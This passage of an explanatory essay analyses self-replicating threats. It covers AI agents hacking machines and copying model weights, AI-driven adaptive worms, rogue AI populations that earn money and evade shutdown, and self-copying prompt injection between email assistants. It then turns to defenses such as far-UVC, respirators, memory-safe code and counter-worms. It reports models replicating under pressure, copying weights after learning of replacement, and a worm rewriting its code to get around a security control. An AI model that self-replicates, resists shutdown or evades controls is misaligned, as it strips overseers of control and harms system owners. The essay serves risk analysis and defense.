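Pan and colleagues reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves when asked. The forum essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* accepts that such systems can copy themselves to other file systems and adapt when something goes wrong. It adds that they didn't meet the stricter standard of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. That standard also requires a system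 to earn money and acquire computing power.

*SOCK* (2025), a set of tests for eight models, counts a copy on the same machine as self-replication, but treats copying to another machine as much harder and more relevant to risk.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, splits self-replication into 20 families of tasks, covering obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes RepliBench's main result, which is that in 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would meet it.

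The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new hardware and keeping their access to it.

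The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Its tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. If four stages each have a 60% chance of success and the chances are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 13% of the time, even if nobody tries to stop it.

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, told each AI agent they tested to break into a machine and install a working model there. The open-weight models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's because they had no access to their own.

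| Model | Released | Model copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

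The table excludes runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, but this offers little protection. As the UK AI Security Institute notes, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse.

The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies did the same in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B, a copy succeeded against the second target 9% of the time and the third 6%.

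R is the number of machines each copy attacks before somebody stops it, multiplied by the chance that an attack produces a working copy, and it has to stay above 1 for growth to continue. At a success rate of 6%, a copy has to attack about 17 machines just to replace itself. At 33% it has to attack three, and at 81% one or two.

In the tests, the researchers chose each target, equipped it with a suitable graphics processor and told the agent how to reach it. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no additional defenses. An attacker on the open internet would have to find such machines, and most computers with flaws that easy to exploit probably don't have the hardware to run a large model. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer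 purely theoretical,' study finds*. That description seems fair, but such a worm could still do a great deal of harm.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Some researchers have tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an agent gets a routine job on a cluster of machines, where heavy demand or a shortage of resources might prompt it to start more copies of itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in similar realistic scenarios and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models attempted to replicate when under pressure.

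This is weak evidence that AI systems try to escape control. Engineers normally handle heavy demand by starting more copies of a program, so an agent may do the same as part of its job. The copies can still cause harm if they use up resources that other services need.

In a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues that more closely resembled an escape, some models tried to copy what appeared to be their weights to another server after reading that their operators would replace them. However, the researchers had designed the situation so that copying served the model's goal. A year later, the UK institute reported that there was still no evidence of models replicating spontaneously.

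### Prompts that copy themselves

An attack can spread between AI systems by copying instructions rather than a model. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants that search old messages for useful material when drafting a reply. The attacker sends an email with instructions that make the assistant copy them into its reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply and may later do the same.

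Here only text replicates, and the victims' own assistants copy it, so the attacker doesn't need to move a large file or find a graphics processor. But every copy has to pass through an assistant that somebody operates, and a company that runs assistants for millions of people could filter the text for all of them at once, much as GitHub deleted infected packages from npm.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

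Earlier worms carried fixed code and could enter only machines with the flaws their creators had chosen to exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, plan an attack and try something else if it fails. The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm captures a machine without such a processor, it sends its queries to a machine that has one.

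The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one known flaw or common mistake, such as a default password. They released one copy of the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

In an average run, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8%. It gained administrator control of 23.1, but didn't always install itself afterwards. The average run reached about five generations of copies, and the longest chains reached seven. Over all 15 runs, the attempts went as follows.

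| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Identified its flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained an administrator's control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% |

About one attempt in three therefore produced a copy. Two-thirds of the failures at the break-in stage came from faulty attack code, often after the model had chosen a suitable method. Other copies of the worm made up for these failures by repeatedly attacking machines that had withstood earlier attempts. The researchers wrote tools for installing the worm because the model made too many mistakes when it had to do everything itself, and these tools contributed much to the high success rate in the last row.

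The worm was much slower than Code Red. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model.

The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as only the machines that were hard to infect remained. The difference between linear and exponential growth matters for any forecast. Growth from one machine to half of 33 takes about four doublings, so if growth had been exponential, the doubling time would have been about 30 hours. At that rate the worm would reach 10,000 machines in 17 days, whereas at a constant 3.3 machines a day it would take more than eight years.

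A network of 33 machines is too small to show which figure is closer for a large network. The straight line may partly reflect the experiment's setup. In the main runs, all copies used a shared pool of graphics processors that the researchers provided, so capturing another machine didn't add computing power. A worm that ran on captured processors might start more slowly and speed up later.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine was vulnerable, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or any other active defense. The experiment measured how well the worm could break into weak machines, but not how well it could find a few weak ones among many strong ones or avoid detection. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they used a model well behind the best available, both of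 which an attacker could improve on.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a security control, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had expected that they couldn't trust any safeguard inside a machine the worm controlled, so they enforced its isolation from outside those machines. They released the paper before peer review and withheld the worm's code, which makes the worm harder to misuse but also makes the results harder for others to check.

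### Why one patch doesn't stop it

Installing one patch everywhere can reduce the number of machines vulnerable to a worm with fixed code, N, to zero. But for an adaptive worm, N includes every machine with any flaw the worm can exploit.

Suppose there are ten such flaws, and each occurs independently in 10% of machines. A worm that uses only one of them can infect 10% of machines, and a patch for that flaw stops it completely. A worm that can use all ten can infect

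1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

of machines. If every owner installs one patch, 61% are still vulnerable. If the worm's R0 was 2 before any patching, the owners have to eliminate seven of the ten flaws to bring R below 1. Patching still works, but defenders have to do much more of it before the outbreak shrinks.

Many weaknesses also have no patch. A company that leaves a default password in place, for example, can be vulnerable even if its software is fully up to date. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited such mistakes about as often as it exploited documented software flaws.

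An adaptive worm could use many ordinary flaws, each found on fewer machines, so an attacker would not need the elite exploit that GovAI considers the main obstacle to a major worm. This would lower the entry cost, provided that the model can find and exploit those flaws reliably enough.

Three machines in the test network had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. Many owners take weeks to install a patch, and such a worm could attack in the meantime. A worm with internet access might look up new flaws itself. Otherwise, the attacker would have to keep sending it information, and that part of the attack would no longer be automatic.

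### Whether the next victim is free

Guan and colleagues say that the attacker's marginal cost per infection is zero because the worm runs on stolen computing power. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, said more cautiously in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that the cost "would drop to nearly zero".

AI systems that copy themselves can tailor an attack to each victim at a marginal cost close to zero. Code Red's marginal cost was already that low, but until now attackers had to pay skilled people to develop a different method for each victim, so anyone who wanted a million victims had to use the same method on all of them.

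Stealing computing power matters because running the model costs money. Suppose the computing for each captured machine costs $20. An attacker who rents the hardware pays $20 million for a million machines, so the attack has an ordinary marginal cost and the cost ratio still describes it. If the worm steals the computing power, the victims pay instead, and the problems with the cost ratio return.

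The evidence that the worm can run on stolen computing power is indirect. The main runs used the researchers' own processors, so the researchers tested separately whether the worm could install its model on a captured machine with a graphics processor. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Air and colleagues' chain of four machines adds some support, because each copy ran on the machine that the previous copy had broken into. Neither experiment showed a large outbreak running entirely on captured hardware.

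Even if new victims cost the attacker nothing, the worm can run out of computing power. It has to capture new graphics processors at least as fast as defenders disconnect the ones it already has. In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines, or 15%, counted as having one. If captured machines have processors in that proportion, and installation works 68.8% of the time, each processor must support

1 / (0.15 × 0.688) ≈ 10

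captures before somebody disconnects it. If only 1% of machines have a suitable processor, the number rises to about 145. So a worm of this kind could have plenty of vulnerable targets and still die out because too few of them can run its model.

The worm could avoid this limit by stealing customers' API keys for commercial models. It could then use a more capable model without having to move a large file. But the company that runs the model could block the stolen keys or refuse the requests. Guan and colleagues left this option out to show that an AI-driven worm doesn't need it.

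### Systems that multiply against their developers' wishes

In 2024, METR described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI agents operate outside anyone's control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and grow into a large population. METR found no decisive barrier to this.

The idea builds on an earlier standard, autonomous replication and adaptation. The definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) requires a system to be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and to turn money or other resources into more computing power. The system doesn't have to escape by itself, because somebody might steal or publish its weights. Google DeepMind has described a similar loop, in which agents earn money, buy resources, copy and improve themselves, and then earn more.

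Such a population would have no attacker in the usual sense. The developer would already have paid to build the model, and the outbreak could happen without anyone intending it. In this respect, it would be more like a natural epidemic or a laboratory accident than a weapon.

Money can limit the growth as strictly as infection does in a disease. Suppose each copy rents its hardware for $50 a day and earns $60, and setting up another copy costs $500. Each copy has $10 a day left over, so the population can grow by

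$10 / $500 = 2%

a day, which doubles it in about 35 days. If investigators find and close 3% of the copies every day, the population shrinks. If earnings fall to $45, the copies can't pay for the hardware they already have. Earnings probably would fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same jobs or the same fraud victims, and banks and employers would learn to recognize them.

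Running on stolen hardware avoids rent but makes a model harder to conceal. A model that uses a processor heavily slows down the owner's work and raises the electricity bill. A copy that runs only when nobody is likely to notice has less time to find its next machine. Freitas found a similar conflict between speed and concealment for self-replicating machines, whose waste heat would reveal them.

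The most capable models can run in the fewest places, because they need several powerful processors working together. Most such hardware is in data centers whose operators measure its use. A small model can run in many more places but is less able to earn money, break into machines or avoid mistakes. Improvements in small models therefore matter more for this danger than new records set by the largest ones.

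Shutting down servers faster than a self-replicating AI system could replace them would end an outbreak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that monitoring and shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI system could replicate reliably. But many server owners in different countries would have to act, and few of them may know that they are hosting a copy.

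The same paper argues that copies which hide better or earn more would gradually replace the others. This requires the copies to differ, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that exact copies of the weights don't evolve. Its experiments instead use tiny models that write the code and training material for their own offspring. A large model couldn't do anything close to this to itself without a lot of compute. Selection could still act on the parts that are easier to change, such as a copy's instructions, stored notes or attack code. Guan and colleagues' worm, for example, changed its own code within a week.

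*The AI Risk Spectrum* also reported that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while autonomous replication probably requires work lasting weeks. That gap has since narrowed. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

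Companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter security, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026, as Air and colleagues recount. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release. These changes don't show that the companies think autonomous replication is impossible, and Anthropic has since published one of the most alarming studies of it.

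### Spreading through cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether cheap household devices could supply what a small AI model needs to run. According to The Indian Express article *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, the company's researchers ran a Google model with 26 billion weights across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and showed replication across a simplified test network. These results bear on the common objection that AI models are too big to move around and lack the computing power to keep running on their own.

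*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that small models could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it when the researchers removed some of the security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (dpa-AFX, 2026) notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centers.

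Anthropic used Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices, to estimate how far an AI worm could spread. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Kimwolf held more than two million devices at its peak, mostly TV boxes. Anthropic expected an AI worm to take days to copy itself.

Even a worm that copied itself slowly could spread across two million TV boxes within months. If each copy needed 15 boxes, there would be room for about 133,000 copies. Reaching that number from a single copy takes 17 doublings, which is 51 days if each doubling takes three days and about four months if each takes seven. Many owners never update a cheap TV box, and no company could switch off all the copies at once. Defenders would have time to study the worm, but they might have no quick way to repair the devices.

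Anthropic called its estimates rough because they rest on one type of device and one past network. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the work matched other recent findings but that nobody had independently verified it. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

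Martin is right that running a small model on cheap televisions isn't a crisis, but the experiment refutes the objection that household devices could never supply enough computing power. It doesn't show whether a small model could break into ordinary devices with their protections in place often enough to keep R above 1.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies already use language models in attacks. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code tool for 80% to 90% of the work, including finding targets' weaknesses and collecting passwords. People still made the main decisions, and the system didn't spread by itself.

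The closest known case to an AI-driven worm is PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google described in November 2025. It prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that security software wouldn't recognize it, and it tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google thought the malware was still in development and couldn't yet break into a victim's network. Gemini ran on Google's servers, so Google could cut off the malware's access to it.

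Chandrasekaran considers people who use AI to improve their own attacks the biggest current threat, ahead of AI systems that act by themselves. The record so far supports this view, but it covers a period when most models couldn't have acted by themselves. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months to February 2026, so the absence of an outbreak before then is weak evidence about the years after.

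## Defenses in place beforehand and defenses that spread by themselves

Most defenses against a self-replicating attack start after the attack does, and every doubling time of delay doubles the harm. Defenders can avoid this delay with standing defense, protection that is in place before an attack and works without identifying it first. If standing defense holds R below 1 from the start, the response delay no longer matters. Defenders can also try to outpace the attack with a replicating defense, a countermeasure that copies itself or spreads by itself.

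### How coverage lowers R

A standing defense protects only where somebody uses it. Suppose a share c of all transmission happens in those places, and the defense blocks a share e of it there. Then

R = R0 × (1 − c × e)

For cleaned air, e depends on how quickly germs leave the air of a room. Engineers count this in air changes per hour. At one air change per hour, ventilation supplies as much clean air every hour as the room holds. A filter or lamp that removes or kills germs at the same rate provides one equivalent air change. If a room has a air changes and defenders add b equivalent ones, the airborne germs fall to

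a / (a + b)

of their former level. An office with 2 air changes that gains 10 more keeps one-sixth of its airborne germs. If the risk of infection is proportional to the amount people inhale, e is five-sixths. It is smaller for two people talking face to face, because they breathe each other's air before any device can clean it.

Respirators, which are masks that seal to the face and filter the air, block nearly all transmission between two people who both wear one. In the invented example below, 60% of a disease's transmission happens in public buildings, 30% in homes and 10% outdoors. Each cleaned room gets the same improvement as the office.

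| Defense | R if R0 is 3 | R if R0 is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air in public buildings | 1.5 | 5 |
| Respirators in public buildings | 1.2 | 4 |
| Clean air in public buildings and homes | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Respirators in public buildings, clean air in homes | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Respirators work almost perfectly where people wear them, but respirators alone don't contain even the slower disease, because people take them off at home.

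### Cleaned air and far-ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet lamps have killed airborne germs for decades. The usual kind can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim it across the top of a room, where it cleans only the air that rises that far. Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* describes how such lamps greatly reduced the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia. Later trials elsewhere found smaller effects, probably because many children also caught measles outside school, for example on the bus.

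Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates skin, so lamps can shine on an occupied room. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4% in a room-sized test chamber. *Exploring Far-UVC* expresses a similar result as 184 equivalent air changes per hour, compared with the minimum of 5 that American health authorities recommend. Neither figure measures a drop in infections, and Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes the technology, has called for trials that randomly assign lamps to whole buildings. Researchers also need to know more about long-term effects on eyes and the ozone that the lamps produce.

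Far-UVC lamps are attractive mainly because they work before anyone knows there is an outbreak. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* points out that masks and vaccines require someone to notice the disease and decide to act, whereas widespread far-UVC could end an outbreak without anyone ever detecting it.

It is uncertain how much cleaning indoor air could lower R. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, in a version since revised, estimated that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would reduce transmission of a measles-like disease by 68%. If measles has an R0 of 15, that leaves an R of 4.8. The same reduction would bring a disease with an R0 of 3 down to 0.96.

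Far-UVC lamps have become cheap enough to compete with air filters. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (Kaufman, 2026) compares a $500 lamp with the best filter, run at half speed because people unplug noisy machines. The table gives the five-year cost of one equivalent air change per hour for each.

| Room | Far-UVC lamp | Filter at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 square meters, 2.5-meter ceiling | $53 | $106 |
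| 240 square meters, 2.5-meter ceiling | $230 | $848 |
| 240 square meters, 6-meter ceiling | $316 | $2,035 |

A filter cleans the same amount of air per minute in a room of any size, but a lamp's light reaches further in a bigger room. In the small room, a filter at full speed costs the same as the lamp. The lamp figures come from simulation software. Kaufman was responding to Damon Binder's case for filters. Binder accepted the cheaper lamp but thought Kaufman might have overstated how much filters lose at lower speeds.

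*Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) models restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany. In an ordinary winter, the lamps' benefits were 30 to 290 times their cost in Switzerland and 10 to 110 times in Germany. In a severe pandemic, the ratios rose to between 1,000 and 20,500. These returns are suspiciously high, and the model still needs testing in real buildings. It may overstate the benefits because a diner who avoids infection in a restaurant may catch the same disease at home a week later. But even if the winter benefits are ten times too high, the lamps would at least break even.

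### Stockpiled respirators

An elastomeric respirator, which is reusable and has a rubber-like facepiece, typically filters out at least 99% of particles and costs less than $50, according to *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defenses that should work against any pathogen. If two people in a room both wear one that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, only one particle in 10,000 passes between them. Across a population, the reduction is much smaller if some people refuse to wear one. If one person in ten never does and people mix at random, the refusers keep infecting each other, and an R0 of 15 falls only to about 1.5.

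The essay cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or about $200 million a year if they last ten years in storage. The essay also suggests that 30 million could cost less than $500 million, which assumes a price below $17 each. The US government bought about 2.7 million respirators in 2023 and 2024. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommended a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, also about $50 each.

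By the essay's figures, six months of good disposable masks cost $45 to $90 per person, so the price difference between disposable and reusable masks isn't huge. The Center for Health Security (2025) nonetheless calls a large enough stockpile of disposable masks "prohibitively expensive". The stronger arguments for reusable masks are that they filter roughly ten times better, take up less space and don't depend on foreign factories during an emergency.

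Stockpiled respirators work without any information about the pathogen, but they don't stop infections until somebody notices the outbreak and hands them out. *The Four Pillars* therefore sets two further goals: critical workers should have a respirator within 24 hours, and monitoring should detect any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so monitoring must detect the disease by the time about one person in a thousand has caught it.

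### Software that resists worms in advance

Slammer, Code Red and WannaCry all exploited memory errors, in which a program writes data outside the space reserved for it and an attacker uses the overflow to run code. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent nearly all of these errors. In November 2025 Google reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in its Android system, down from 76% in 2019. Its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these vulnerabilities per line as its older code. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, without rewriting all its existing code. Its engineers also spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust, so the protection may take little extra work once programmers know the language.

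Memory-safe code raises the entry cost of a worm like Slammer, but it doesn't help against attacks that use default passwords or stolen publishing keys. Segmentation, which divides a network into separate sections with few permitted connections between them, helps at least partly against those attacks.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and a worm with an R0 of 2 gets in. In an open network it hits about 8,000. Now divide the network into 100 segments of 100 machines. The worm hits about 80 machines in the first segment, and each has a 0.5% chance of passing it to another segment. On average an infected segment infects

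80 × 0.005 = 0.4

others. The outbreak ends after about 1.7 segments, or some 130 machines. With segments of 300 machines, the same calculation gives 1.2, and the worm can spread through the whole company. Segmentation therefore has its own threshold, at about 250 machines per segment in this example.

Diversity also reduces R. If four incompatible systems each run on a quarter of all machines, a worm that can infect only one of them loses three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. An R0 of 3 drops to 0.75. Diversity is much less likely to contain a fast worm, because an infected machine can attack for days before anyone repairs it. A worm like Code Red reaches a new vulnerable machine about every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. Diversity would cut that to 18 a day. The worm would spread more slowly and could infect only a quarter of the machines, but it would still spread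 among them. The company also has to maintain four systems instead of one.

An AI-driven worm weakens this defense because it can work out a different attack for each system. Guan and colleagues suggest isolating networks more widely, checking that every connection has permission, and adapting their own program to find and fix weaknesses before a worm can exploit them.

### Quiet years and attackers who plan around the defense

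Standing defenses are easy to cut because they cost money even in years without an outbreak, and nobody sees the outbreaks they prevent. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) proposes a trust fund that would pay for biological monitoring over several years at a time and release emergency money automatically. It also proposes a reserve of companies that agree in advance to lend laboratories, factories and computing power in a crisis, modeled on the arrangement in which airlines promise aircraft to the US military.

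The objection about quiet years is weaker for defenses with everyday uses. Clean air prevents colds, and memory-safe code stops ordinary break-ins. A stockpile of respirators does little until an emergency, so it is probably the defense most in danger of neglect.

Attackers can also choose a germ that resists the lamp. Kaufman's figure for the small room is a median over 25 bacteria and viruses, and the same lamp provides from 0.4 to 44 equivalent air changes depending on the germ. A filter removes particles regardless of which germ they contain, so an attack is harder to plan against a room that has both a lamp and a filter.

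A study from RAND considers three scenarios that would each defeat different defenses. In the fast scenario, a lethal disease spreads between people before countermeasures are ready. In the silent one, it infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, so nobody puts on a respirator. In the saturating one, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, as mirror bacteria might. Respirators would protect less against contaminated soil and dust because only the exposed person's respirator filters out the pathogen. That gives a 100-fold reduction, compared with 10,000-fold between two people who both wear one.

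*The Four Pillars* answers that any pathogen still has to enter a human body, and that the lungs are the hardest route to close. That seems right for people, and is a good reason to prefer physical barriers over defenses that target a list of known germs. The argument doesn't cover attacks on crops or livestock.

### When the defense starts late

A replicating defense has to make up for its late start. Suppose an attack starts with n copies and doubles every A days, and the defense starts d days later, also with n copies, and doubles every B days. After t days there are

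n × 2^(t/A) copies of the attack and n × 2^((t − d)/B) copies of the defense.

The numbers are equal when t/A = (t − d)/B, which gives

t = d × A / (A − B)

This date is in the future only if B is smaller than A. A defense that starts later than the attack, with the same number of copies, overtakes it only if it grows faster.

In this example, an attack doubles every three days and a defense starts ten days late. The last column shows what changes if the defense starts with eight times as many copies as the attack did.

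| Doubling time of the defense | Catches up, equal starting sizes | Catches up, eight times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | day 15, after 32-fold growth | day 10.5, after 11-fold growth |
| 2 days | day 30, after 1,000-fold growth | day 12, after 16-fold growth |
| 2.5 days | day 60, after a million-fold growth | day 15, after 32-fold growth |
| 3 days | never | never |

A defense that starts small gains little from growing slightly faster than the attack. If it doubles every 2.5 days, it catches up only on day 60, and the attack may well run out of targets before then. Starting with more copies helps much more, because the defense then needs fewer doublings. The attack has grown about tenfold by day 10, when the defense starts, so a defense with more than ten times the attack's original number of copies is ahead immediately and stays ahead as long as it grows at least as fast.

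Winning depends on what each defensive copy does, not just on having as many copies as the attack. Consider a counter-worm, a program that spreads like a worm but repairs the machines it enters. Suppose it spreads as fast as the attack, but the attack has ten times as many copies when the counter-worm starts. If the counter-worm can only protect machines that are still clean, the ratio stays the same until no clean machines are left, and the attack ends up with ten-elevenths of all the machines, or 91%.

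If the counter-worm can also enter infected machines and remove the attack, it has more targets than the attack does and eventually clears the whole network. But it does so late. In the simplest model, the attack hits a share

1 − ln(1 + k) / k

of all machines before the counter-worm is finished, where k is the attack's lead in copies. For a lead of ten, that is about 76%. If the attack merely steals processor time, this could be a great success. If it erases data on arrival, the counter-worm has saved only about a quarter of the machines.

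### Immune cells and vaccines that spread

The immune system is a defense that replicates. The body keeps only a few cells that recognize any particular virus, but when one of them meets its target, it divides repeatedly. In mice, a few hundred such cells can become about ten million in roughly eight days, after about 15 doublings.

This defense grows quickly, but two controls usually limit it. The cells generally need several signals before they multiply, and more than 90% of them die once the infection is over. These controls sometimes fail, as in autoimmune diseases, in which immune cells attack the body's own tissue. The cells that survive an infection remain as memory cells, so the next response starts with more copies. A vaccine gives the same head start without the disease.

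Some researchers also want vaccines that spread by themselves, mainly for wild animals that nobody can catch and inject in sufficient numbers. Around 2000, Spanish scientists weakened myxoma virus, which Australia had released to kill rabbits, and added a gene from the virus that causes a second rabbit disease. They vaccinated about half of some 150 rabbits on a small island near Menorca. A month later, roughly half of the other rabbits had antibodies. The vaccine was never widely used. Other groups have since worked on similar vaccines against Lassa virus in rats and Ebola in apes.

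Designers can make such a vaccine safer by keeping its reproduction number below 1, so that it dies out, like an outbreak below the containment threshold. At a reproduction number of 0.5, it reaches about twice as many animals as a vaccine that doesn't spread, for the same work. But it never grows exponentially, so it can't overtake a growing epidemic.

The oral polio vaccine shows that a vaccine that spreads can mutate and cause the disease it is meant to prevent. It contains a weakened live virus that vaccinated children pass to others, which immunizes some people who never received the vaccine. Where few people are immune, however, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyze. In 2020, strains descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than 1,000 people, while wild polio paralyzed 140. The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, and health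 workers now use a version that is less likely to regain that ability.

People who catch a vaccine from a neighbor haven't agreed to it, and it may be dangerous for those with weak immune systems. In 2022 Filippa Lentzos and colleagues warned in *Science* that work on self-spreading viruses was eroding a long-standing norm against releasing them. A vaccine virus released in one country can also spread to others and cause problems there, as the virus from Armand-Delille's two rabbits did. And a method for making a vaccine spread well could help someone build a weapon.

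### The Welchia counter-worm

On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. A week later somebody anonymously released Welchia, a worm that entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author had programmed it to delete itself the following January.

Welchia looked for machines to repair by sending huge numbers of probes, which caused much of the harm. It nearly halted web services on 50,000 computers on the US Navy and Marine Corps network, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing the patch and was about to install it. Information Security News carried a report that technicians then struggled to send out a real fix because the worm had used up the bandwidth.

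Outside the Navy, Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, so passengers in Vancouver had to check in by hand, and it interfered with computers that handled Medicaid and food stamps in Kentucky, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. OODA Loop reported that it also slowed State Department systems at six or more embassies and 14 passport offices. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that even successful repairs could bring a network down when many of its computers downloaded the patch at once.

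Accounts differ on how badly the Navy network was disrupted. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Nicholas Weaver passed on a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and he called the episode "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. In Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), officials said that the network never fully crashed and that people could still use the programs on their own computers.

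Other counter-worms might not do harm. In 2001 a programmer had published CRclean, which was designed to wait for a machine infected with Code Red to probe it and then clean that machine, so it would have added little traffic. But a counter-worm that waits is slower to find infected machines, and one that searches quickly needs much of the same bandwidth as the attack. With either kind, an untested patch might break something on a stranger's computer. The Navy was testing Microsoft's patch because of that risk.

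### Cheap copies that defenders control

Defenders can copy a defense cheaply without making it spread by itself. A software company writes one patch, and its servers send it to hundreds of millions of machines whose owners have agreed to receive updates. Each additional copy costs almost nothing, as with a worm. The servers can start sending the patch to all the machines at once, so it doesn't need to spread from a few copies. The company can also stop sending it at any time.

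A faulty update also reaches everyone at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Companies can reduce this risk by testing updates on a small share of machines first, though each day of testing gives a worm another day to spread. How long they should wait depends on the worm's doubling time. A one-day test adds little risk if an attack doubles every week, but it is far too slow against one like Slammer.

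Governments can occasionally clean machines whose owners do nothing. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program that spread through USB drives, from about 4,200 American computers. French investigators had taken over the server that the infected machines contacted for commands, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. American courts approved the operation. The FBI couldn't have used this method against an attack that receives no commands from a server.

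### Defensive machines

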